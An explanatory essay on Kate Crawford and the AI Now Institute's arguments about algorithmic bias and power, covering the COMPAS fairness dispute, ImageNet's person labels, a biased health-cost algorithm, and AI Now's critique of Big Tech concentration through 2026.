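# Kate Crawford and the AI Now Institute on bias, power and AI safety

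## Kate Crawford, the AI Now Institute and the 2016 op-ed

Kate Crawford is an Australian researcher who studies the social and political effects of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker, who then led a research group at Google, founded the AI Now Institute in New York to study these effects. Much of their early work concerned algorithmic bias, in which an automated system systematically disadvantages some groups of people in how it treats or describes them. Crawford and the institute both argue that this bias grows out of unequal power and that engineers cannot remove it just by fixing software.

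This has put them at odds with people who worry about AI for other reasons. Frontier safety is work to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models, including loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Much of it addresses misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intend. Some people who do this work think a capable enough misaligned system would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Crawford called that worry a distraction in a New York Times op-ed in June 2016.

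### Crawford's work and the institute's history

Crawford has been at Microsoft Research since at least 2013. Times Higher Education lists her as a senior principal researcher there, a research professor at USC Annenberg and an honorary professor at the University of Sydney. A prominent critic of the technology industry, she has done most of her work on AI while employed by one of its largest firms. That is relevant to her arguments about corporate power, though it isn't evidence for or against them.

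Crawford first published on mobile phones and social media, then on "big data", and later on AI. Many of her AI works have co-authors. She and Vladan Joler made *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), a map of the labour, data and natural resources behind an Amazon Echo. She and the artist Trevor Paglen made *Excavating AI* (2019), about the images that developers use to train AI systems. She alone wrote the 2016 op-ed and the book *Atlas of AI* (2021), which traces bias to the act of classifying people and to the power of those who classify them.

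AI Now began as a symposium in the summer of 2016, the first of its name and part of the Obama White House's series of workshops on the future of AI. According to the AI Now Institute, it gathered 100 experts for a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, with a public programme in the evening. Crawford, Whittaker, Madeleine Clare Elish, Solon Barocas, Aaron Plasek and Kadija Ferryman wrote the report that followed.

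The institute opened at New York University on 15 November 2017. Crawford told the launch audience that the introduction of powerful new tools is "deeply connected to power", according to *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, published by NYU's engineering school, Tandon. She also praised AI's potential to cut energy use and help decode ancient languages.

Crawford co-wrote several of AI Now's reports, though people often credit her with everything it has published. She and Whittaker wrote the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) with Alex Campolo and Madelyn Sanfilippo. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues' *AI Now Report 2018* (2018) had ten authors. Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues' *AI Now 2019 Report* (2019) had sixteen, including Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who are now the institute's co-executive directors. The landscape reports of 2023 and 2025, which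 trace AI's harms to the concentration of power in a few companies, come from Kak and West, not Crawford.

The AI Now Institute has operated independently of the university since mid-2022. It says that foundations pay for its work, that it takes no money from corporate donors, and that funders do not shape its findings. It did have corporate funders in the past. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute* names Microsoft Research and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among them. InfluenceWatch is partisan and gets the institute's founding date wrong by ten years, but it cites AI Now's own website for these funders. Whittaker remains the institute's chief advisor, while InfluenceWatch reports that Crawford no longer had an active role there by June 2024.

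### The argument of the op-ed

Crawford's New York Times op-ed *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* opens with warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines becoming smarter than humans. She wrote that these warnings had attracted millions of dollars and "spawned a multitude of conferences", and called this hand-wringing a distraction from problems AI was already causing. She argued that developers were building sexism and racism into the machine-learning systems that sort people and choose which advertisements they see, and that the results might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts.

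Crawford noted that Google's photo application had labelled black people as gorillas, Nikon's camera software had misread Asian people as blinking, and Hewlett-Packard's webcam software had trouble recognising people with dark skin. She attributed these failures to the photographs that engineers choose for training, because a system that learns from pictures of mostly white people will do worse on everyone else. The most serious example was a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An investigation the month before had found that it wrongly marked black defendants as dangerous about twice as often as white ones.

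The op-ed's title comes from the last step of its argument. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted at the time, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence were affluent white men, and that for them, perhaps, the biggest threat was "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced marginalisation or bias, she wrote, the threats had arrived. She concluded that because AI will reflect the values of the people who make it, it matters who designs the systems and who sits on company boards.

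The op-ed makes at least three claims, and they need different evidence. The first is that AI systems were already harming people along lines of race and sex, which can be judged by the examples. The second is that talk of superintelligence takes attention away from those harms. The op-ed's only evidence for this is the money and the conferences, and neither figure shows that anyone working on discrimination lost anything. Later studies have tested whether existential warnings distract. The third claim, about who does the worrying, is a plausible explanation of why a group of people might notice one danger and miss another. But it can't show that the danger they noticed is unreal, and Crawford's "perhaps" suggests that she knew she was guessing at motives.

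### The case to scientists

That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made a more careful version of the argument in *Nature*. In *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), they pointed out that hospitals, banks, employers and courtrooms were already using autonomous systems. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". They added that nobody had an agreed method for assessing the systems' sustained effects on the people concerned.

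Crawford and Calo argued that the three existing ways of responding to AI's social effects were useful but insufficient. Companies would "deploy and comply", releasing a system and then fixing whatever caused an outcry, as Google did after its photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. Designers would consult likely users about their values, but usually assumed that somebody would build the system anyway. Commentators would run thought experiments about a superintelligence that destroys humanity or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. The car puzzle gives little help with the questions a city faces, such as whether to spend money on public transport instead of driverless cars.

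Google had proposed a "red button" that researchers could press if an AI system seemed to be getting out of control. Crawford and Calo list it under "deploy and comply", next to the photo fix, and treat it as one more thing that a company does to keep critics quiet. The paper they cite for it is a technical study of how to interrupt a learning system, which a frontier safety researcher would more likely see as an early attempt at a hard problem.

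Crawford and Calo instead proposed "social-systems analysis", which means considering how a system might affect everyone it touches, at every stage from conception to regulation. For example, police in Chicago used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that it made those people more likely to become police targets and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine the history of the police data, weigh it against what residents said about policing in their neighbourhood, and ask whether the police used similar techniques to predict which officers would commit misconduct.

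Another of their cases, which does not involve race, is a model that predicted complications in pneumonia patients. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them needing further care, and the model learned that they were safe. This is a small case of misalignment, though Crawford and Calo do not use the word. The doctors wanted to know who was in danger, but the model had learned who was recorded as needing further care. The two camps can therefore be looking at the same kind of failure. An engineer might stop at the model, while Crawford and Calo would also examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that shaped the records.

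Crawford and Calo wrote that AI might help to detect and reduce human prejudice, and they did not think that machines must do worse than people. Crawford and Whittaker took the same position that September in an essay that Boing Boing (2016) excerpted. Their key concern was that institutions were adopting systems whose accuracy and effects nobody had rigorously studied.

### Testing the strongest example

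The court score is the op-ed's best evidence, since it affects people's liberty and is backed by numbers. The score is called COMPAS, and it was made by Northpointe, a company now called equivant. Northpointe based it on 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. Race was not one of the questions. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years.

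Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe disputed the conclusion. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that these statistics ignore the different rates at which the two groups reoffend, and that the right test is whether a score predicts equally well for both. COMPAS did reasonably well by that test. Roughly six in ten of the defendants it flagged as medium or high risk reoffended, whether they were black or white, so a judge could read a flag in much the same way for either group.

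*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's two-year dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1% instead of 36.2%. This does not vindicate the vendor, because the mistake has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica made famous. It matters more for the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is the kind of figure the vendor's defence relies on.

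Both sides had their sums roughly right, but they were measuring different things. A better score could not, in general, have satisfied both. For example, imagine two groups of 100 people that differ only in how many reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the score flags go on to reoffend, and it misses 40% of those who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 40 |
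| Reoffenders whom the score flags (60%) | 30 | 24 |
| Everyone whom the score flags | 50 | 40 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 20 | 16 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 60 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 27% |

The third row follows from the second: if 30 reoffenders make up 60% of the flagged, then the flagged number 50. Nobody has treated group A more harshly, and yet an innocent member of group A is half as likely again to get a flag. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is

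$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times(1-m)$$

If *v* and *m* are equal across two groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or catches no reoffenders. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved theorems of this kind within months of the ProPublica story.

The real gap, 45% against 23%, is wider than the one in the table because COMPAS caught a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones. By the formula, catching a larger share while *v* stays the same means wrongly flagging more of those who did not reoffend. A court could narrow the gap by requiring a higher score before flagging a black defendant, but it would then miss more black reoffenders, and a flag would no longer mean the same thing for the two groups.

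This weakens the op-ed's use of the example. Crawford offered the error rates as a sign that developers were building discrimination into the algorithm, but the gap alone can't show that. Developers with no intent to discriminate would also have produced a gap if their score was imperfect, equally predictive for both groups, and applied to groups with different recorded rates of reoffending. Her explanation of the camera failures doesn't apply to the score either. More varied photographs can improve a face detector, but no amount of extra data makes the two kinds of fairness compatible here.

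Black defendants who would not have reoffended were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high risk, and the proof does not make that acceptable. It shows that somebody has to choose which mistakes to tolerate and who will bear them. Northpointe had in effect made that choice, with a formula it kept secret from the defendants. In 2018, Whittaker, Crawford and their colleagues accepted that the two kinds of fairness generally conflict, and concluded that applying fairness formulas indiscriminately was unlikely to settle a question of policy. They also warned against trying to fix the problem by deleting sensitive information from the data. Women reoffend less often than men in many places, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk of reoffending.

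ProPublica could count people as reoffending only if their offences came to the attention of the police. If officers in Broward County were quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, then part of the difference in *p* is a difference in policing, and the vendor's appeal to base rates assumes some of what is in dispute. The COMPAS figures don't show whether this happened, a question Crawford and Calo had raised about the Chicago data. They also don't show how often the judges would have erred without a score.

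## Crawford's case that bias comes from classification and power

In the 2016 op-ed, Crawford blamed several of AI's failures on the photographs that engineers had chosen for training. Over the next five years, she came to think that the problem starts earlier, when someone decides to sort people into categories and has the power to impose those categories, so better photographs alone would not fix it.

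### "The Trouble with Bias"

Crawford gave a lecture called "The Trouble with Bias" in December 2017 at NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, and Microsoft Research (2018) interviewed her about it the following February. She, Solon Barocas, Hanna Wallach and Aaron Shapiro had reviewed the computer-science papers on bias. Most of the papers counted a system as biased if it denied somebody a job, bail or credit. They called this allocative harm, in which a system withholds a resource or opportunity from a group. They thought the field was neglecting representational harm, in which a system depicts or labels a group in a demeaning way, even if nobody loses a loan or a job.

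Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. Crawford's example, according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, was a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see such an advertisement and reject the applicant. Packt Hub, a technology site, goes further in its notes on the lecture and puts representational harm at the root of all allocative harm. Sweeney's finding can't support that claim, because it concerns the advertisements and not what employers did after seeing them.

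Harm of this kind is hard to repair, partly because there may be no correct representation to restore. Google's image search for "CEO" used to return almost entirely men, and Google eventually adjusted it. Suppose one chief executive in ten is a woman. Results with one woman in ten would match the current share, but many people would prefer a world where half of chief executives are women, and the results could show that instead. Testing the software can't determine which to show. Crawford asked the engineers "whose idea of neutrality is at work?"

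Crawford also told them that categories change with the culture that makes them. Domino's *On Ingesting Kate Crawford's "The Trouble with Bias"* recounts her example of Facebook, which went from two genders to fifty-six in four years. Her gravest example was René Carmille, who saved people from the death camps in the Second World War by sabotaging a census. A more accurate census would have been worse for the people it counted. Crawford wanted engineers to test systems on different populations before release and to work with experts from other fields, but also to ask who wants people classified and why.

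The distinction between the two harms became popular among engineers. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), a guide to what can go wrong in building a machine-learning system, uses it and credits the 2017 paper by Barocas, Crawford and their colleagues.

### How ImageNet came to label people

In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen applied the argument to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that dates from 2009. Researchers competed every year to build programs that could recognise a subset of the pictures, and many people trace the current era of AI to a neural network's win in 2012.

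Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, describe how the collection was made. Two of them, Li Fei-Fei and Jia Deng, had helped to create it. The original team took its vocabulary from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and queried search engines for each noun. It then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a word, its definition and a batch of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million candidate images this way.

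The team started with WordNet's nouns and then looked for pictures of all of them. This works for apples, but WordNet also contains "snob", "debtor" and "kleptomaniac", so workers had to judge from photographs which strangers fit those words. The team dropped words that WordNet marked as slurs or as offensive, and it required more agreement among workers when a word was hard to picture. Many insulting labels still got through. Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob". There were also separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a face doesn't show academic rank.

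Crawford and Paglen compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from a person's features. They argue that politics enters a training set at every level, from the overall classification scheme to the individual label, so there is "no easy technical 'fix'". Deleting the insulting labels would leave the assumption that a photograph can show what sort of person someone is.

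To make the labels visible, Paglen's studio trained a classifier on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the software found the face and labeled it. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a "provocation", and it worked as one, but it is weaker as evidence about AI in use. Most research relied on the competition's 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). Crawford and Paglen write that training sets like these have made their way into many products. Roulette shows what a product trained on the person labels would do, but not that such a product exists.

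### What the clean-up fixed

ImageNet's makers announced a clean-up on 17 September 2019, just as the art project Roulette was drawing attention. They had begun work a year earlier and had disabled most downloads in January 2019, so Roulette can't have prompted the clean-up. Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* does say that Roulette brought the problem more attention. Of 2,832 person categories, the team judged 1,593 unsafe, either because the word was offensive or because it could offend when misapplied, as with religion or sexual orientation. Removing these categories eliminated 600,040 images and left 577,244.

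Crawford and Paglen told The Art Newspaper (2019) that they applauded a first step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. The clean-up went beyond deleting insults, however. Yang and colleagues also checked whether each word names something visible in a photograph, which "philanthropist", for example, does not. Even the inoffensive word "Bahamian" had collected mostly pictures of people in traditional costume, because search engines return the most distinctive pictures and workers agree most readily on those. Of the 1,239 categories that had passed the first test, 158 passed this one. By March 2021 ImageNet (2021) had removed 2,702 person categories, about 95% of the total.

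This repair is better than the essay's argument would suggest. The engineers had accepted the point about physiognomy and turned it into a rating scale. But twelve graduate students in one university department had made the first judgement of what was offensive, and the people in the remaining photographs had still not agreed to be included. Balancing the pictures by skin colour, gender and age also required more classification, because the team first had to have workers label people by those traits.

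Crawford and Paglen's best example of the limits of correction is IBM's response to critics who had shown that its face-recognition software often failed on darker skin. IBM built a dataset of almost a million Flickr photographs, balanced for skin tone, age and gender, and added measurements of facial symmetry and skull shape. The people in the photographs didn't know. Crawford and Paglen say that such work "simply serves to improve the efficiency of surveillance systems". That seems too strong, since better software does help a woman whose webcam can't find her face, though not a woman whom the police are using it to track. The dataset can be equally well balanced in both cases, so one can't tell from its balance who benefits.

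### Lyons's criticism

The sharpest critic of *Excavating AI* was Michael Lyons, who helped create one of the datasets it analyzed. In 1996 he and two colleagues asked ten Japanese women to photograph themselves posing expressions such as anger and fear. Crawford and Paglen used the resulting dataset, JAFFE, to illustrate how a training set is structured, and showed its pictures at exhibitions in Milan and Paris.

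Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, objected that the women had agreed only to non-commercial scientific research, and that the Paris show was part of a Prada event at the restaurant Maxim's. Pictures of the exhibits spread online, and Getty Images offered for sale one that clearly showed a woman's face, until Lyons persuaded the agency to take it down. Crawford had said that anyone who recognised a face could have it removed, but Lyons replied that consent has to come beforehand. It is hard to see a good answer to this, given that Crawford and Paglen had criticised ImageNet and IBM for using people's photographs without their knowledge.

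Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, also disputed Crawford and Paglen's claim that JAFFE was made to help machines recognise emotions. The team that made it wanted to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception, and a file that came with the pictures warned that no expression was a pure case of one emotion. Other researchers later made JAFFE into a training set. The journal *AI & Society*, which had republished Crawford and Paglen's essay, eventually corrected it. According to their *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), the editor removed a figure over "copyright and consent concerns" and cut the sentence about JAFFE's purpose.

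That mistake is embarrassing for a method that its authors call an archaeology of datasets, because the main purpose of such a method is to work out why people built a dataset. The mistake does less to weaken their doubts about reading emotions from faces, which some of Lyons's own figures support. When the women posed fear, observers gave fear the highest rating for only a quarter of the pictures. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one woman's angry pose as anger.

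### The argument of *Atlas of AI*

In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Crawford extended her argument from datasets to the whole AI industry. The chapter on earth covers the materials mined for AI, such as lithium, and the chapter on labour covers Amazon's warehouses and the Mechanical Turk workers who label data. In the chapters on data and classification, she returns to ImageNet and the collection of material without consent, and discusses Amazon's failed attempt to sort job applicants with software. In the chapter on affect, she criticises emotion recognition, much of which goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman's research with posed faces. In the chapter on the state, she discusses the surveillance software that Edward Snowden revealed and Project Maven, a military image-recognition project that Google's employees opposed.

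In Crawford's account, bias appears at the end of a long series of decisions that some people make about others. By the time an auditor finds unequal error rates, a company has already collected the pictures, paid the labellers, chosen the categories and found a customer. Equalising the error rates changes none of this, so Crawford prefers to start by asking who asked for the system and who gains from it.

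Reviewers mostly praised the book. In *Nature*, Virginia Dignum likened its exploration of AI to that of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which is about misalignment. But Crawford criticises the use of emotion recognition in job interviews as potentially inaccurate without addressing the argument that human interviewers are even more biased. The book's breadth also makes it less useful for understanding what causes bias. A lithium mine may well be an injustice, but it doesn't help explain why a hiring program would mark women down, so the explanation has to come almost entirely from the chapters on data and classification.

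### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation of bias, based on a commercial program whose workings the researchers could examine. The program scored patients for a scheme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile. By industry estimates, programs of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year.

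The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. Cost was a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the thing its users care about, here the need for care. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were. The program would pass the fairness test that the makers of COMPAS had proposed for their own score if it were judged on cost, but it fails that test when judged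 on illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically, and that the share would be 46.5% if the gap in health disappeared. The second number comes from a simulation, though people often quote it as the result of fixing the program. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. They did not bring in sick white patients who had also scored too low, though a program that ranked everyone by illness would select some of them.

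To get a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new programs that differed only in what they predicted, then looked at the 3% of patients each program ranked highest.

| What the program predicts | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
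| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the proxy from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The new program was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which is preferable if the scheme is meant for sick people.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a proxy that combined health with cost. Before the change, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The combined proxy cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

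The study also includes some of the comparison with human decisions that *Atlas of AI* lacks. Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the scheme were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. The doctors corrected a little of the bias, but far less than a program with a better proxy would have.

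### Misalignment or injustice

This can naturally be read as misalignment. The hospital wanted to find the patients who needed help, but the program predicted cost, which did not match need. This reading explains, without assuming a prejudiced programmer, why leaving out race did not help and why a better forecast of cost would have been no fairer. It also points to the repair that worked, which was to change what the program predicted. The researchers did this while keeping the inputs and the training method, and removed most of the bias they had measured. That result is awkward for Crawford, who had told Microsoft Research that there is "no quick technical fix to bias". But the researchers also say that choosing a good label takes deep knowledge of the field, which supports her call in the same interview for experts from each field to help design such systems.

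The misalignment reading does not explain why cost was wrong in this particular direction. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work even for people with insurance. They also cite research on how doctors perceive Black patients' intelligence and tolerance of pain, and on distrust of health care that some studies trace to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Some of this is close to what Crawford means by representational harm, though difficulty reaching a clinic is not. Replacing cost with another proxy gives sicker patients more of the places in one scheme, but it does not change the difference in spending between Black and white patients.

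Crawford's reading also draws attention to who chose the proxy. The manufacturer did, but the Society of Actuaries also judged ten leading programs by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar ones. One firm's greed is therefore a less likely explanation than the availability of billing data and the institutions' shared concern about their bills.

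This case is hard to describe as "misalignment", because misalignment depends on what designers or users intend, and the patients were neither. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, because saving money was part of the scheme's purpose. An insurer that cared only about its bills would have found nothing to correct. *Excavating AI* mentions a project to train drones to pick out violent people in a crowd. Crawford would still ask whether the police should have a drone that did this perfectly, even though it would be aligned with the force that bought it.

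The health study supports her claims about power more than her claims about classification. The program did not sort patients by race, and the researchers found the bias only because they did so themselves, using the race that patients had reported to the hospital. A general refusal to classify people would have kept the bias hidden. Crawford's advice in 2017 was less sweeping, and these researchers would have a good answer if asked who wanted the categories and why.

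The two readings are mostly compatible, since a proxy can be the wrong target and past discrimination can determine whom it misses. They differ on when the work is finished. An engineer who sees the problem only as misalignment can stop once the score tracks illness. Crawford would then ask why the scheme has so few places and why Black patients were sicker to begin with.

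## AI Now's case that bias follows from corporate concentration

Crawford traces bias to whoever has the power to classify other people. In its later reports, the AI Now Institute names the companies it thinks hold this power. It attributes AI's harms, including discrimination, to the concentration of power in a few companies, which control the data, computing power, money and political access that AI depends on. The institute took about seven years to make this its central argument, and its recommendations to governments changed a good deal in that time.

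### From better testing to bans

The 2016 report mostly called for research. It recommended developing better ways to measure whether AI systems are accurate and fair, and it asked the government to clarify that laws on hacking and copyright do not forbid outsiders to study them. It also called for wider access to datasets and computing power, which anticipates AI Now's later argument about corporate concentration.

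In 2017 the AI Now Institute told public agencies in areas such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems. Any system they did use should be open to public auditing, and companies should test their products before release, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers call for more accountability in AI systems*. At this stage the institute wanted more audits, which are tests of an AI system for errors or unfair results, by its maker or by outsiders.

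The 2018 report put more emphasis on regulation. Biometric Update's *AI Now Institute calls for regulation of facial recognition* highlights two of the report's ten recommendations: separate AI rules for each sector, and a high threshold of consent for facial recognition, which notice alone would not meet.

In April 2019 Sarah Myers West, Whittaker and Crawford published *Discriminating Systems*, which argued that discrimination in the AI industry's workforce and discrimination in its products reinforce each other. Women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, and only 2.5% of Google's whole workforce was black. The three wanted companies to publish pay, including bonuses and shares, by race and gender, and to ask whether some systems should exist at all. The paper repeats the op-ed's point about who designs AI and adds figures. Those figures show a skewed workforce,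 but not that a more diverse team would have built different products. It is hard to see how a more diverse team would have helped with the health program that predicted cost, for example, since the whole sector was used to predicting cost.

By December 2019, the AI Now Institute wanted regulators to ban affect recognition, software that claims to detect emotions or personality, in important decisions such as hiring and insurance pricing. This was the first recommendation in its *2019 AI Now Report*. The report also recommended that governments and businesses halt facial recognition in sensitive settings, according to The Next Web. Crawford and her colleagues drew on demands that tenants, students and workers had made that year to halt such systems.

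A ban of this kind is a bright-line rule, which forbids a practice outright without weighing each case. An inspector enforcing the ban needs to know only whether an employer uses the software, not how its error rates differ by race.

### "No AI without Big Tech"

*Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) is about the tech companies. Kak and Myers West had just finished advising the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, and ChatGPT came out during their last month there. They call the concentration of economic and political power in the tech industry "the core problem that AI presents" and write that there is "no AI without Big Tech", by which they chiefly mean Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

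Kak and Myers West credit Big Tech firms with three advantages. The first is data. Companies that watch people most closely have an edge in making consumer AI, and they buy other companies to widen it. The second is computing power. Only a handful of firms own the data centres that large models need, so start-ups rent from them, and Kak and Myers West call the start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The large firms can also put pressure on customers who might compete with them. In 2023 Microsoft threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers building potential competitors to GPT-4. The third advantage is geopolitical. Politicians increasingly treat the companies as national assets in a race with China, which makes them harder to regulate.

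Taken literally, the slogan is false. COMPAS scored defendants from a questionnaire, a task that doesn't require a giant data centre. The slogan fits large models much better, but many of the harms the institute documented in its early years came from simpler software.

Kak and Myers West accept that AI systems often fail to work as claimed and often discriminate, but they call these visible problems "only the tip of the iceberg". When the AI Now Institute used the same image in 2017, the hidden part was undiscovered cases of bias. In 2023 the hidden part is that people may not know a system is being used to judge them, or how it works, and so have little say. Correcting the errors would not change this, because a job applicant rejected by a perfectly accurate program still couldn't contest the decision. That is a reasonable complaint, but it is about power and would hold without any bias,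 so evidence for it isn't evidence that concentration causes bias.

### *Artificial Power* and the market in 2026

In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) found that the main players had hardly changed in two years. They listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). They wanted people to ask whether OpenAI's power is good for society rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

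In the chapter on what to do, the AI Now Institute complains that the most prominent stories about AI risk concern "technically framed bias or existential risks", which are often remote from people's material lives. It would rather campaign on prices, wages and data centres. Nine years earlier, Crawford complained that talk of superintelligence distracted people from bias, but her old institute now considers bias, at least as engineers describe it, a distraction too.

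The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), another chapter of the same report, makes the economic argument that the owners of computing power can charge a lot for it if it stays scarce, and will sell more of it if models become cheaper to run, because people will use them more. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 17% in a day, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The institute attributes the rise to these companies' control of the products and data centres through which cheap AI would reach customers. If demand collapses, electricity companies and their other customers may have to pay for power plants that nobody needs, because data centres' minimum contracts last only two years on average.

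An argument in which the same firms win whatever happens is hard to test. The report's claims about profit also conflict. Brennan and colleagues say that "no profit-making use cases exist yet", or are even on the horizon, but the economic chapter describes Meta using AI to improve its advertisements and raise revenue at little extra cost. They give figures for the developers. OpenAI had lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion, and Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. These losses don't show that AI has no profitable uses, because a developer can lose billions while its customers and its cloud provider make money.

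The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% of companies saw some effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. That is hard to square with there being no profitable uses, though it's a modest result after so much spending. Investors have had doubts too. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*

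The claim about market structure has held up better, with one large exception. The strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all on the 2025 list. Computing power still matters a lot, even to Chinese rivals. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

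Start-ups are the exception. Kak and Myers West wrote in 2023 that start-ups were "as a rule" competing to be bought by one of the big firms. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead become very large companies themselves, and by November 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), although it had started without a search engine or a phone to promote its product. Google has both, and its Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in a year, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). Control of distribution clearly helps a company gain users, but it did not keep OpenAI out of the market.

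The newcomers also still depend on the large companies that rent them computing power. When Microsoft agreed in October 2025 to let OpenAI restructure as a more conventional company, it received a stake of about 27% and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. The market has gained perhaps two powerful firms since 2023, and it is still very concentrated.

### Four priorities, and the objection to audits

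Kak and Myers West set four priorities in 2023. The most important is to make companies prove that a product does no harm, as makers of food and medicine often must, rather than leave the public to discover the harm afterwards. They also want privacy and competition regulators to work together. They think Google's Privacy Sandbox would limit tracking by other firms while strengthening Google's own ability to collect data.

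Their third priority is to notice when companies adopt a weaker form of a critic's demand. Microsoft supported a Washington state law on facial recognition that required audits and consultation, while many campaigners wanted to ban police use. Lastly, they want campaigners to look beyond legislation. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a group of nuns, used their rights as Microsoft shareholders to seek a ban on selling facial recognition to governments.

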